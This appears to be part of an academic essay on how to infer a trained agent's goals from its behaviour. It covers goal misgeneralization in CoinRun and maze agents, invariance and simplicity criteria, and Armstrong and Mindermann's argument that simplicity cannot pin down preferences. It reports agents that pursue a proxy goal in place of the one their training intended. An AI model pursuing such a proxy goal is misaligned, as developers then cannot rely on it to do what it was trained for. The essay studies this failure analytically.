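When fitted to three quarters of the data, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. If an agent tended to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores could predict all three choices.

This is good evidence that one unchanged set of preferences can predict much of what a trained network does in new situations. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and a preference acquired in the first stage of training often persisted through a second stage with a different object, so the preferences were not simply those that the last stage had rewarded. The evidence comes from one maze game and one type of network, with a single training run for each sequence of objects.

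These scores may measure what the agents could recognise rather than what they wanted. An agent that sees black objects poorly will consistently choose them less often. An agent that mistakes blue crosses for red ones will show a stable preference for blue crosses.

Brown and Young's own model of how the preferences develop shows why choices cannot settle this. It gives an object with features φ the value

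φ · Sw,

where w is a short list of numbers that change as the agent trains. S is a matrix that represents how readily the network learns to value each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. The agent's choices in the tests depend only on the product Sw. A low value could come from either factor, as with beliefs and utilities. Brown and Young could estimate S because they knew how they had trained each of 298 agents (the original 108 and others that had trained with distracting objects) and assumed that S was the same for all of them. Someone who only observes the choices of a single agent doesn't have that information.

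### Ambiguity in the training environment

Training can leave a goal undetermined for the same reason that observation can. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives, U and V, if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition that the training covers. Langosco and colleagues had already pointed out the parallel between this ambiguity and experimental unidentifiability.

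Friedl and colleagues then define goal misgeneralization in terms of optimal behaviour. The agent must be optimal for the training objective under all training conditions, and under new conditions it must be optimal for some other objective while doing very badly on the original one.

The lemma assumes a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal under the training conditions. Suppose those conditions are ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective V, meaning that the same policies are optimal for both. Suppose also that under some other condition, every policy that is optimal for V does very badly on U. Then the method may produce an agent that pursues V everywhere, because that agent is optimal during training. This agent misgeneralizes, since it does very badly on U under the other condition.

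The lemma shows only that this can happen. Real training methods favour some optimal agents over others. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with coins in the right-hand fifth of the level. This training was still ambiguous between "get the coin" and "get the coin if it is in the right-hand fifth", yet the agents went on to collect coins anywhere. Training was similarly ambiguous for the maze agents whose cheese was confined to a small region, but they generalized much less well.

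Friedl and colleagues are mainly concerned with how to train AI systems to report what they believe. In one of their examples, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned either to give the correct answer or to predict what the engineer would say. The two goals lead to different answers only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

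To apply the invariance criterion to this model, an observer would need to have such code in the test set and know where the errors were. The observer could plant errors and check that other engineers miss them.

### Goals with a condition built in

An obvious objection to the criterion is that a single goal can require different things in different circumstances. For example, the disjunctive goal "get the coin if it is beside a wall, otherwise go right" never changes, and it fits both the training levels and the levels with a displaced coin. An observer could even write a goal that lists what the agent does in each environment in the set. If such goals are allowed, the criterion rules out nothing.

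But a list of this kind can only cover environments in which the observer has already seen the agent act. The remedy is to fix the goal first and then test it in other environments, as Brown and Young did by holding back a quarter of their data. A bare list makes no predictions about those environments. A disjunctive goal that is more than a list does make predictions, and they can be wrong. To test them, one changes the things that the goal mentions, as Woodward's distinction suggests. The earlier proposal to put a coin and a piece of wall on a ledge away from the direct route would do this:

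| Position of the coin | Goal is to go right | Goal is to get the coin anywhere | Goal is to get the coin if it is beside a wall, otherwise go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Alone on a ledge | Runs past | Makes the detour | Runs past |
| On a ledge beside a piece of wall | Runs past | Makes the detour | Makes the detour |

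Banning conditions from goals altogether would be a mistake. "Collect shields while there are monsters, otherwise apples" fairly describes the intended behaviour in *Monster Gridworld*, although a simpler goal of eating apples and avoiding attacks explains the same behaviour.

The most natural description of what a system has learned may also include a condition. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknown variables, asking the user for the value of each before giving the answer. Gopher asked suitable questions when an expression had one unknown or three. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. This description fits all the cases and does not seem contrived to save the theory.

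Amin and Singh's framework can also represent conditional goals. Their reward functions assign a value to every state, so a coin beside a wall and a coin on its own can have different values. An experimenter with full control over the dynamics could discover both values. But if only a limited set of game levels is available, several goals will usually fit the observed behavior, including some contrived ones, and the observer needs another reason to choose among them, such as simplicity.

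### A blind spot that never goes away

The last column of the table has a second interpretation. An agent would behave the same way in all three rows if it wanted the coin wherever it was, but recognised it only beside a wall and otherwise expected to find it further right. The condition about the wall can therefore belong to either the agent's goal or its perception. A permanent failure to recognise coins away from walls is as stable as a goal, so it passes the criterion as an unchanging rule for forming beliefs.

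More environments can then make an observer more confident of the wrong answer. If Amin and Singh's procedure offered this agent a choice between a lone coin and the right-hand end of the level, the agent would choose the end every time, because it expects a coin there and does not recognise the one on offer. The procedure assumes that the agent acts optimally, so it would assign a higher value to the end than to the coin, and further experiments would only make that mistaken estimate more precise.

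The definition of Friedl and colleagues would give a similar verdict for this agent. Faced with a lone coin, the agent behaves optimally for the objective of reaching the end but does badly at getting the coin, so its failure would count as goal misgeneralization. However, their framework assumes that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes. If the CoinRun agent counts as observing the coin, this assumption rules out a mistake about the coin, and the two sides dispute whether the agent made one.

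Even if two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible environment, a developer needs to know which is true, because repairing the agent's perception would help only if the agent wants lone coins. The scale of a reward function doesn't affect which repair would work. Someone who only wants to predict an agent whose weights will never change can reasonably treat the difference between the descriptions as no more real than the difference between dollars and cents. Separating the descriptions requires changing the agent's beliefs or internals as well as its surroundings.

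The criterion works better when an agent fails to recognize an object only some of the time. If the agent runs past a coin against one background but makes a detour for the same coin against another, an observer can maintain that it never wanted lone coins only by adding the background to the goal. Each further exception makes the goal-based explanation less believable, while poor vision would explain all of them.

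### Choosing the environments

The verdict can also depend on which environments the evaluator chooses. On CoinRun's training levels alone, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" all pass the test, and only levels with displaced coins or altered walls can begin to distinguish them.

Amin and Singh offer a partly automatic way to choose environments when the experimenter has a fixed set of them and cannot create arbitrary dynamics. At each step, the experimenter picks the environment that would eliminate the most remaining reward functions if the agent behaved in the least informative way. They prove that, with somewhat more than n experiments, this method comes close to the best guarantee any strategy could give with n.

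Their simulations show that a single environment may reveal little. In mazes of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the most accurate single-maze method they tried misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5 on average.

The experimenter still has to supply the environments and decide how much weight to give each possible reward function when measuring what remains. Supplying the environments is likely to be harder. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. It might have learned to arrange meetings wherever Alice prefers, or to arrange them in restaurants.

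A tester in 2019 could have varied the friends, the dates and the type of food without separating these goals. A situation in which Alice no longer wanted to go to restaurants would have separated them. The tester could have asked for a video call without foreseeing the pandemic, but only after realizing that restaurants might matter. Shah and colleagues point out that training always has many such fixed features, and that it is hard to anticipate which ones will change.

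The result depends on which environments the observer chooses, but it isn't arbitrary. Once the observer has stated the environments and the rule for beliefs, the goal either predicts what the agent does in them or it doesn't. Woodward treats scientific generalizations the same way. The ideal gas law can explain a gas's pressure because it holds over a range of temperatures and volumes.

A claim about an agent's goal should therefore specify the environments it covers. "In levels with ordinary graphics, this agent runs to the right whether or not it passes a coin, and continues through the end wall if it can" is less impressive than "this agent wants to go right", but a developer can see from it which conditions somebody has tested. Two observers who tested different environments can both be correct. They really disagree when their results lead them to predict different behavior in an environment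 that neither of them tested.

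## Preferring the simplest goal and beliefs

One agent might want only the coins beside a wall, while another wants every coin but recognises coins only when they are beside a wall. Rearranging the level cannot distinguish these agents, and neither can requiring one unchanged goal. An observer might still prefer one description because it is simpler. The parsimony criterion makes this preference a rule by selecting the goal-belief pair with the shortest description among those that fit the behaviour.

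### Measuring simplicity in bits

To measure simplicity, the observer first chooses a language, such as a programming language. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a short description, because one line of code can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

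A short description is worth little if it predicts badly. The usual way to weigh simplicity against fit is to give a pair with a description of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight. After observing some behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

P(pair | behaviour) ∝ 2^(−ℓ) × P(behaviour | pair).

The most probable pair is therefore the one that minimises

ℓ − log₂ P(behaviour | pair).

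The first term is the number of bits needed to state the pair, and the second is the number needed to record whatever the pair failed to predict. For example, if the pair gave a probability of 1/8 to a choice the system made, that choice adds 3 bits to the second term.

The agent may be seeking the end of the level, or it may be seeking the coin and expecting to find it there. Both explanations predict the same run, so their second terms are equal and only the length of each description matters. Parsimony can therefore be used to choose between them even though moving the coin can't distinguish them. But the choice depends entirely on the prior weights, and testing the agent on more levels of the same kind could not correct it.

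### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used this kind of scoring to decide whether it makes sense to ascribe a goal to a system at all. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings and by beliefs and desires. Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a falling stone follows, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description of the network that picks its moves would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because both kinds of description are about equally simple.

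Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when the observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by a goal. Write x for the system's inputs and y for its outputs. The observer averages over many possible devices d and many possible goals u, giving each a prior weight w:

M_dev(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x)

M_agt(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x)

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce those outputs, and π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent with goal u would. If the observer starts with even odds, then

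P(agent | x, y) = M_agt / (M_agt + M_dev).

In the general theory, each weight can be 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the description of the device or goal.

Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that an agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε. Suppose a path has ten steps, and exactly one of four moves is best at each. The path has probability 1/11 if the agent always chooses the best move, and 1/35,640 if it errs three times. An agent moving at random would take any given path with probability 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. So a goal can explain a path much better than chance does, even if the agent makes several mistakes.

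They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices reacted only to the cell in front and the last move. They scored each description by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the path, so a lower score means a better explanation. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description scored 11.31 and the device description scored 18.16. When it ran in circles, the agent description scored 37.48 and the device description scored 18.01.

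In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. Treated as an agent with a single goal, it scored 92.14, worse than its 64.49 as a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the score as an agent fell to 30.30. The invariance criterion would have ruled out a change of goal. Here, allowing one only lengthens the description, and in this case the better fit outweighed the added length.

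### The gridworld test of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues used these formulas to make their definition of goal misgeneralization precise. A policy that earns low reward in the new setting counts as goal-directed if its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

To check the definition, they used scripts, not trained policies, to generate four kinds of path on a 20 × 20 grid. In the goal misgeneralization case, the path takes the shortest route to the square where the goal used to be. In the capability failure, the scripted policy has memorized one route but starts somewhere else. It moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the memorized route, in which case it follows that route to the goal.

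| Path | −log probability as agent | −log probability as device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, reached directly | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If the logarithms are natural, the gap of 15.9 for the policy that goes to the old place means odds of about 8 million to 1 in favour of an agent. Both descriptions fit the wandering policy badly, because random moves are hard to predict, but the device description fits slightly better.

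These results confirm that the formulas can distinguish purposeful movement from aimless movement. They are not evidence about trained networks, because the scripts were written to make one path direct and the other random. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Goals without false beliefs

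A more basic limitation here is that the test's agents have goals but no false beliefs. Each candidate goal is to reach a particular square, or to reach the intended goal wherever it is. The agent knows where everything is and departs from the best route only through random slips. All the goals have the same prior weight, so none counts as simpler than another.

The mixture therefore leaves out an agent that wants to reach the intended goal but believes the goal is still at the old square. This agent would walk the same path as one that wants to reach the old square itself. The scores of 14.1 and 30 show that a goal explains this path much better than a reactive rule does, but they don't distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief.

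One could add it by averaging over pairs of a goal u and a belief b:

M_pairs(y | x) = Σ w_(u,b) × π_(u,b)(y | x)

The two rival pairs of goal and beliefs give the path the same probability, so the odds between them after the test would equal the ratio of their prior weights. The agent mixture would still give the path a clearly higher probability than the device mixture would, so the failure would count as goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' definition, whichever pair was true.

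The general theory of Orseau and colleagues allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment and to update it, but neither set of experiments uses this, and it could have mattered. In one of their runs, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the agent description still scored better, at 72.04 against 83.53 (lower is better). Under that description, the detour is a series of random slips, but an agent with a wrong map might also have taken it.

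### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better than chance a given goal predicts what a system does. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

To score the goal of getting the cheese, they consider models of a mouse that pursues cheese with varying competence but is otherwise as random as possible. The randomness keeps the models from assuming more than the goal requires. The best predictor is a model that also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is

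0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A coin toss would score ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that any measure like this one needs some way to exclude goals tailored to the behaviour, since one can always say that a system wants to do exactly what it does. Their measure restricts what the goal can mention. For example, it might mention whether the mouse gets the cheese but not which way the mouse moves. They note that one could instead penalise complicated goals, which their measure doesn't do.

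The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can differ from the one it was optimised for. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid and made the task easier by enlarging the goal region. The score for the true reward fell, because many policies do well at an easy task. When an algorithm searched for a goal instead, the score stayed high. The optimal policies went to the nearest part of the region, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted their behaviour better.

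The measure also doesn't separate goals from beliefs. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. It might dislike cheese and see it accurately, or it might want cheese and confuse left with right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to a policy that does worse than chance, but the mouse would then score −0.69 in either case.

In CoinRun levels with displaced coins, a measure of this sort would presumably give "reach the end" a high score and "get the coin" a low one. Those scores would help predict the agent's behavior, but they would not show that it didn't want the coin, because the measure bases what a coin-seeker should do on the actual level rather than on what the agent believes about it.

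### What a false belief costs

Suppose the observer does allow false beliefs and counts the bits needed to describe them. The following code lengths are invented.

In the first language, naming any goal takes 4 bits, whether it is an object, such as the coin or a crate, or a place, such as the right-hand end. One more bit encodes whether the agent sees the level accurately. If it doesn't, another 4 bits encode where it falsely believes its goal to be. "Wants the right-hand end, sees accurately" therefore takes 4 + 1 = 5 bits, and "wants the coin, falsely believes it is at the right-hand end" takes 4 + 1 + 4 = 9.

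The second language has a 1-bit word for whatever training rewarded and 6-bit words for all other goals. Beliefs cost the same as before.

| Language | Wants the right, sees accurately | Wants the coin, falsely believes it is at the end | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places and objects cost the same | 4 + 1 = 5 bits | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 bits | 16 to 1 for the end-seeker |
| Training reward is cheap | 6 + 1 = 7 bits | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 bits | 2 to 1 for the coin-seeker |

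One could argue for either language. The first seems neutral, while the second reflects that the agent was rewarded only for touching coins. One could also argue for a third language, in which "right" has the shortest word, because Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour easier-to-learn substitutes for the intended goal.

If code lengths stand for prior probabilities, the best language would be one whose code lengths reflect how often training produces each kind of agent. But counting the agents of each kind would already require a way to tell those that seek the end of the level from those that seek the coin.

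A standard mathematical result limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The choice of language therefore matters little when one explanation is vastly longer than another. But the constant can be large, and a single false belief may add very little to a description, so the choice of language can still affect which explanation is shorter.

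Parsimony works much better against an observer who keeps inventing new mistakes for the agent. Suppose the agent's false belief changes from level to level, and no short rule captures the changes, so the observer needs 4 bits to describe it each time. After n levels, the coin-seeker takes 5 + 4n bits to describe in the first language, while the end-seeker still takes 5. In the second language, the coin-seeker takes 2 + 4n bits and the end-seeker takes 7, so the coin-seeker loses its advantage at the second level. After ten levels, its description is 35 bits longer. A permanent blind spot doesn't add bits at every level, because the observer has to describe it only once.

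### Any goal, given a suitable planner

The invented languages allow only a few kinds of mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if an agent can be irrational in any way. They were interested in AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but most of the mathematics applies to any policy.

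They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the entire policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. More observation therefore cannot help, whereas Amin and Singh thought an experimenter could resolve some cases by changing the environment.

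Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy is enough to prove this. So an observer can claim that the CoinRun agent's goal is to die in lava, provided they also assume that it is bad at planning how to get there.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less contrived example of opposite goals leading to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She calls. She may want to win money and infer from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. These goals are opposites, but her beliefs also differ, so she calls in both cases.

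In practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, which amounts to setting her belief. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but say that we already make many assumptions about people when we interpret them this way. They also suggest that the details of her decision procedure could reveal her goal, provided its internal variables mean what they seem to mean.

### Why simplicity does not exclude the strange pairs

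One would expect simplicity to eliminate such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, and they start with three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless of the reward function.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 at each step for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
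- The agent gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward.

Under the first pair, the CoinRun agent is a mechanism without a goal. Under the second, its goal is to make exactly the moves it makes. Under the third, its goal is to avoid those moves, and it always picks the action that serves that goal worst.

These pairs are nearly as short as any pair can be. Take the shortest compatible pair (p, R). By applying p to R, one gets the policy, and from the policy one can build any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. If those instructions never add more than c bits, then

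length of degenerate pair ≤ length of shortest compatible pair + c.

A similar argument covers negation. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, does what p would do given its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. Adding them takes few instructions, so the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c. If (p, R) describes an agent that wants the coin and pursues it sensibly, (−p, −R) describes one that wants to avoid the coin and consistently acts against that goal.

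Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs fit the policy. They also prove the two claims about length, given a language in which the rewriting steps take at most c bits. They argue, but do not prove, that c is small in any reasonable language, and they offer no exact test of which languages are reasonable. They acknowledge that one could design a language that describes the true pair with a single 0 and needs an enormous program for every other pair.

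The claim that the pair we would regard as correct is much longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with three arguments:

- Human biases are complicated. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a full description would have to specify by how much and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so any particular division into planner and reward contains choices that the behaviour does not determine.
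- People have looked for a simple way to derive human goals from human behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

An earlier draft of the paper tried to prove more. In the reviews NeurIPS published (2018), one reviewer objected that the proof relied on an unjustified assumption that an agent's biases remain complicated to describe even when its policy is known. The reviewer also objected that the draft did not bound the constant in its results. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The objection about the constant is still partly valid, because being within c bits of the minimum means little unless c is small.

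Counting a program's running time, or its logarithm, as well as its length does little to rule out the degenerate pairs. The planner that ignores its reward function runs about as fast as the policy itself, so it still counts as simple. The other two degenerate pairs also still count as simple if planners can read the reward function's code, although Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't solve the problem either, because one could use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

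Orseau and colleagues describe a version of the same problem. If a device can be any program, it can be one that takes a goal and plans how to achieve it. An agent's description as a device is then longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of that general-purpose planning program. A device is in effect the first degenerate pair, a planner that needs no goal, so this result is close to the bound that Armstrong and Mindermann prove.

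Suppose that the CoinRun network's exact policy takes a million bits to describe and that c is 200. Every pair that reproduces the policy exactly will take about a million bits or more, because the planner has to include each badly timed jump. The three degenerate pairs will be within 200 bits of the shortest. If an end-seeker and a coin-seeker have otherwise identical planners, a false belief that adds 4 bits to one of them could still determine which is shorter, but both might be longer than a pair that makes no useful claim about the agent's goal.

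### Would the argument also defeat physics?

Critics have replied that the same argument would show that physicists are wrong to prefer simple theories, a conclusion few people would accept. A physical theory consists of laws L and initial conditions C, which together generate the history of the universe, E. So L(C) = E, just as p(R) = π. Here too there are degenerate pairs. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law stating that E then happens, or they could contain all of E, with laws that do nothing. Each of these pairs can use the shortest true theory to write out E, so it is at most slightly longer than that theory.

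The critics also point out that the intended pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy, which the proofs allow. The planner that ignores its reward function has to contain the policy. If the shortest way to write the policy is "apply p to R", the degenerate pair contains p and R plus a few extra instructions, so a search that tried pairs in order of length would find the intended pair first.

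On this view, the arguments for the conjecture do not establish it. Human biases are complicated, but so is human behaviour, so the complexity of the biases does not show that the intended pair is longer than the shortest program for that behaviour. Showing that the pair contains information that the policy does not is also not enough. Many programs could generate the same policy, so each of them, including the shortest, contains information that the policy does not.

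Defenders of the paper answer, among other things, that if many pairs have similar lengths, the intended pair is unlikely to be the very shortest. The critics respond that similar lengths still differ. A theory with a pointless twist is longer than the same theory without it, so a search for the shortest theory will exclude the twist.

This response works against most twists, but less well against negation. "Maximise reward for coins" may be one or two bits shorter than "minimise the penalty for avoiding coins", which would give it odds of 2 or 4 to 1. The order might reverse in a language whose basic instruction was "minimise". The difference in length is therefore weak evidence for deciding whether an agent wants the coin or wants to avoid it.

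Another answer is that this kind of ambiguity matters less for physical theories than for goals. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to *Occam's razor*, describes a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but physicists could use either to make predictions. Two goals that predict the same behaviour are not interchangeable in this way, because an AI system built to satisfy one might act very differently from one built to satisfy the other. Likewise, an end-seeker and a coin-seeker need different repairs.

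The critics answer that physicists want to know both what will happen and what would have happened if things had been different. The degenerate theories get the second wrong. For example, if the only law is that E happens, publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have made no difference.

But the analogy fails because physicists can test the same laws on many initial conditions, which would soon rule out a law that produced E regardless of its input. A policy already includes what the agent would do in every situation, yet the ambiguity between planner and reward remains. The equivalent of a physics experiment would be to keep the planner fixed and give it a different reward function. Watching the agent in new levels doesn't do that, since its goal stays the same.

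*Preferences and biases, the information argument* gives the remaining answer, restating the paper's case as the claim that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's entire policy. An intended pair specifies both what the agent does and where it falls short of its goal, so its description must be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces both. Unless there is a short way to derive the biases from the policy, the intended pair will be longer than the degenerate ones. Nobody has found such a way, and the defenders take this as evidence that none exists.

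That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a procedure can be short to state but impossible to carry out. For example, no philosopher or economist could have followed the instruction "Try every program in order of length until one reproduces the behaviour, then see how it works". Their failure shows that no practical method is easy to find, but it gives little evidence about whether the shortest program for human behaviour contains a recognisable goal.

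Still, the critics' hypothesis is optimistic, because the shortest program for a person or a trained network might not divide into a goal and a planner. It could have many parts, and people would then disagree about which represent what the agent wants and which represent its mistakes. Some of the critics accept this and doubt that simplicity is sufficient, but maintain that the paper has not shown it to be insufficient.

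The exchange doesn't settle the conjecture or undermine the proofs. Even if the intended pair is the shortest, it is at most c bits shorter than the degenerate pairs, and a different choice of language could reverse that difference. If the conjecture is true, the intended pair is not the shortest. Either way, simplicity alone is not a reliable way to find an agent's goal.

### Assumptions that do the work

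The gridworld experiments avoided these difficulties because they allowed so few goals and planners. Langosco and colleagues considered only goals of reaching a square, which excluded the goal of making exactly the moves the agent made. For planners with goals, they considered only those that chose the best move apart from random slips, so they ruled out agents that pursue the opposite of what they want. They also allowed a planner without a goal, called a device, but it could react only to the cell in front of it and its last move. These restrictions explain why the results looked sensible far more than any preference for short descriptions does.

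Armstrong and Mindermann call restrictions of this kind normative assumptions, meaning claims about what counts as a goal or as roughly rational behaviour that the observer cannot derive from behaviour alone. They think people must share many such assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, rejects the view that we can never know what anyone wants, and considers how many assumptions an AI system would need to work it out. In an optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would be enough for the system to start making sense of everything people have written about their own minds. In a pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for that, and the system would learn categories that fit the labelled examples but go wrong elsewhere. As an example of this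 entanglement, Armstrong argues that the influence of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very similar to a taste.

For the CoinRun agent, independent evidence about its perception would play the role of a labelled example. Suppose researchers found a signal inside the network that responded to coins equally well everywhere in a level, and showed that the agent could use it to steer. The observer could then rule out planners that overlook displaced coins, even if they take very few bits to describe.

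## Whether the three criteria agree

Evidence about what the CoinRun agent perceives can outweigh a short description because intervention, invariance and parsimony do different jobs.

One expression shows how they fit together. Suppose an observer makes a series of changes e and records the behaviour y_e that follows each one. The cost, in bits, of explaining all of it by a goal g and a rule b for forming beliefs is

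ℓ(g, b) − Σ log₂ P(y_e | g, b, e),

where the sum runs over the changes. Interventions supply the behaviour. Invariance requires the same g and b in every term, so the observer can't use one goal for levels with a moved coin and another for levels with a permeable wall. Parsimony enters through ℓ(g, b), the length of the description, which decides between pairs that predict the behaviour equally well.

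An observer can also relax invariance by penalizing changes of goal rather than forbidding them, as Orseau and colleagues did for the triangle that switched balloons. An infinite penalty would restore the strict rule.

### What each criterion takes for granted

An intervention is evidence about an agent's goal only if it leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. If correcting a false belief also changes the agent's goal, its next action is poor evidence of the goal it had before. The contrastive finetuning described on OpenAI's alignment blog was meant to avoid this problem.

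Even a clean intervention may reveal an agent's goal only to someone who already knows its beliefs, and vice versa. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent α, and finds the value of α at which the agent switches treatments.

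In a simplified version, treatment A works only when the variable is 1, and treatment B only when it is 0. The agent thinks that A then cures a share a of patients and B a share b. It is indifferent when αa = (1 − α)b, so it switches at

α* = b / (a + b).

If an agent that values every cure equally switches at 0.25, it must think A is three times as effective as B. But an agent that thought the treatments equally effective, and cared three times as much about the patients A can help, would switch at the same point.

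Economists make similar assumptions about people. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers could infer what professional tennis players believe about where to serve because they could reasonably assume that the players wanted to win the game, and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take. To infer preferences from behaviour instead, economists can assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Neither assumption is safe for an agent that has failed after a distribution shift, since the dispute is over whether its goal or its beliefs were wrong.

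Invariance depends on both of the other criteria. Without well-chosen interventions, all the environments may share the feature that matters, as CoinRun's training levels did. Invariance also needs some preference for simple goals, because otherwise a list of what the agent did in each environment would pass the test.

The parsimony test works only if the system's behaviour is varied enough. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour already has a very short description, and attributing a goal to the system could not make it shorter.

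### Cases where the criteria conflict

Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They argue that a test based on compression could mistake the rock for an agent, because its position is ideal for reducing the flow of water. Under their own test the rock is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. The objection is weaker than it looks against Orseau and colleagues, who also score a mechanical description, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short as "it wants to stop the water". The objection has more force against measures that compare a goal only with chance. If the rock could either block the pipe or not, such a measure would give it the same top score as a mouse that always reaches the cheese.

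The formula that Langosco and colleagues used classified the scripted policy that walked to the goal's old position as an agent. Under the adaptation test, a frozen policy, meaning one that can't change, is generally not an agent. The formula tests which description best predicts the path, while the adaptation test checks whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The choice of test affects how failures are classified. If a frozen policy has no goal of its own, it can't have a wrong one, and the goal belongs to the training process, which in CoinRun rewarded the right thing.

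MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through an intermediate variable, the decision scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. The mouse on the icy floor, for example, can reach the cheese only by being in the right square. If it always chooses right, it scores 0.69, the maximum, both for wanting the cheese and for wanting to be on the right. A goal that predicts behaviour perfectly may thus be only a means to another goal. The test that Kenton and colleagues propose can separate the two goals by breaking the link between position and cheese.

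The CoinRun agent ran through the permeable wall, although its critic's estimate of future reward peaked beside the wall. Kenton and colleagues model this type of system as two agents, a critic that tries to predict reward accurately and an actor that tries to choose whatever the critic rates highest. They also accept a coarser model with a single agent that pursues reward. Neither model fits the trained CoinRun network well, since an actor that followed its critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall. "Go right" describes what the network does, but a developer who inferred the network's values from the critic would get a different answer.

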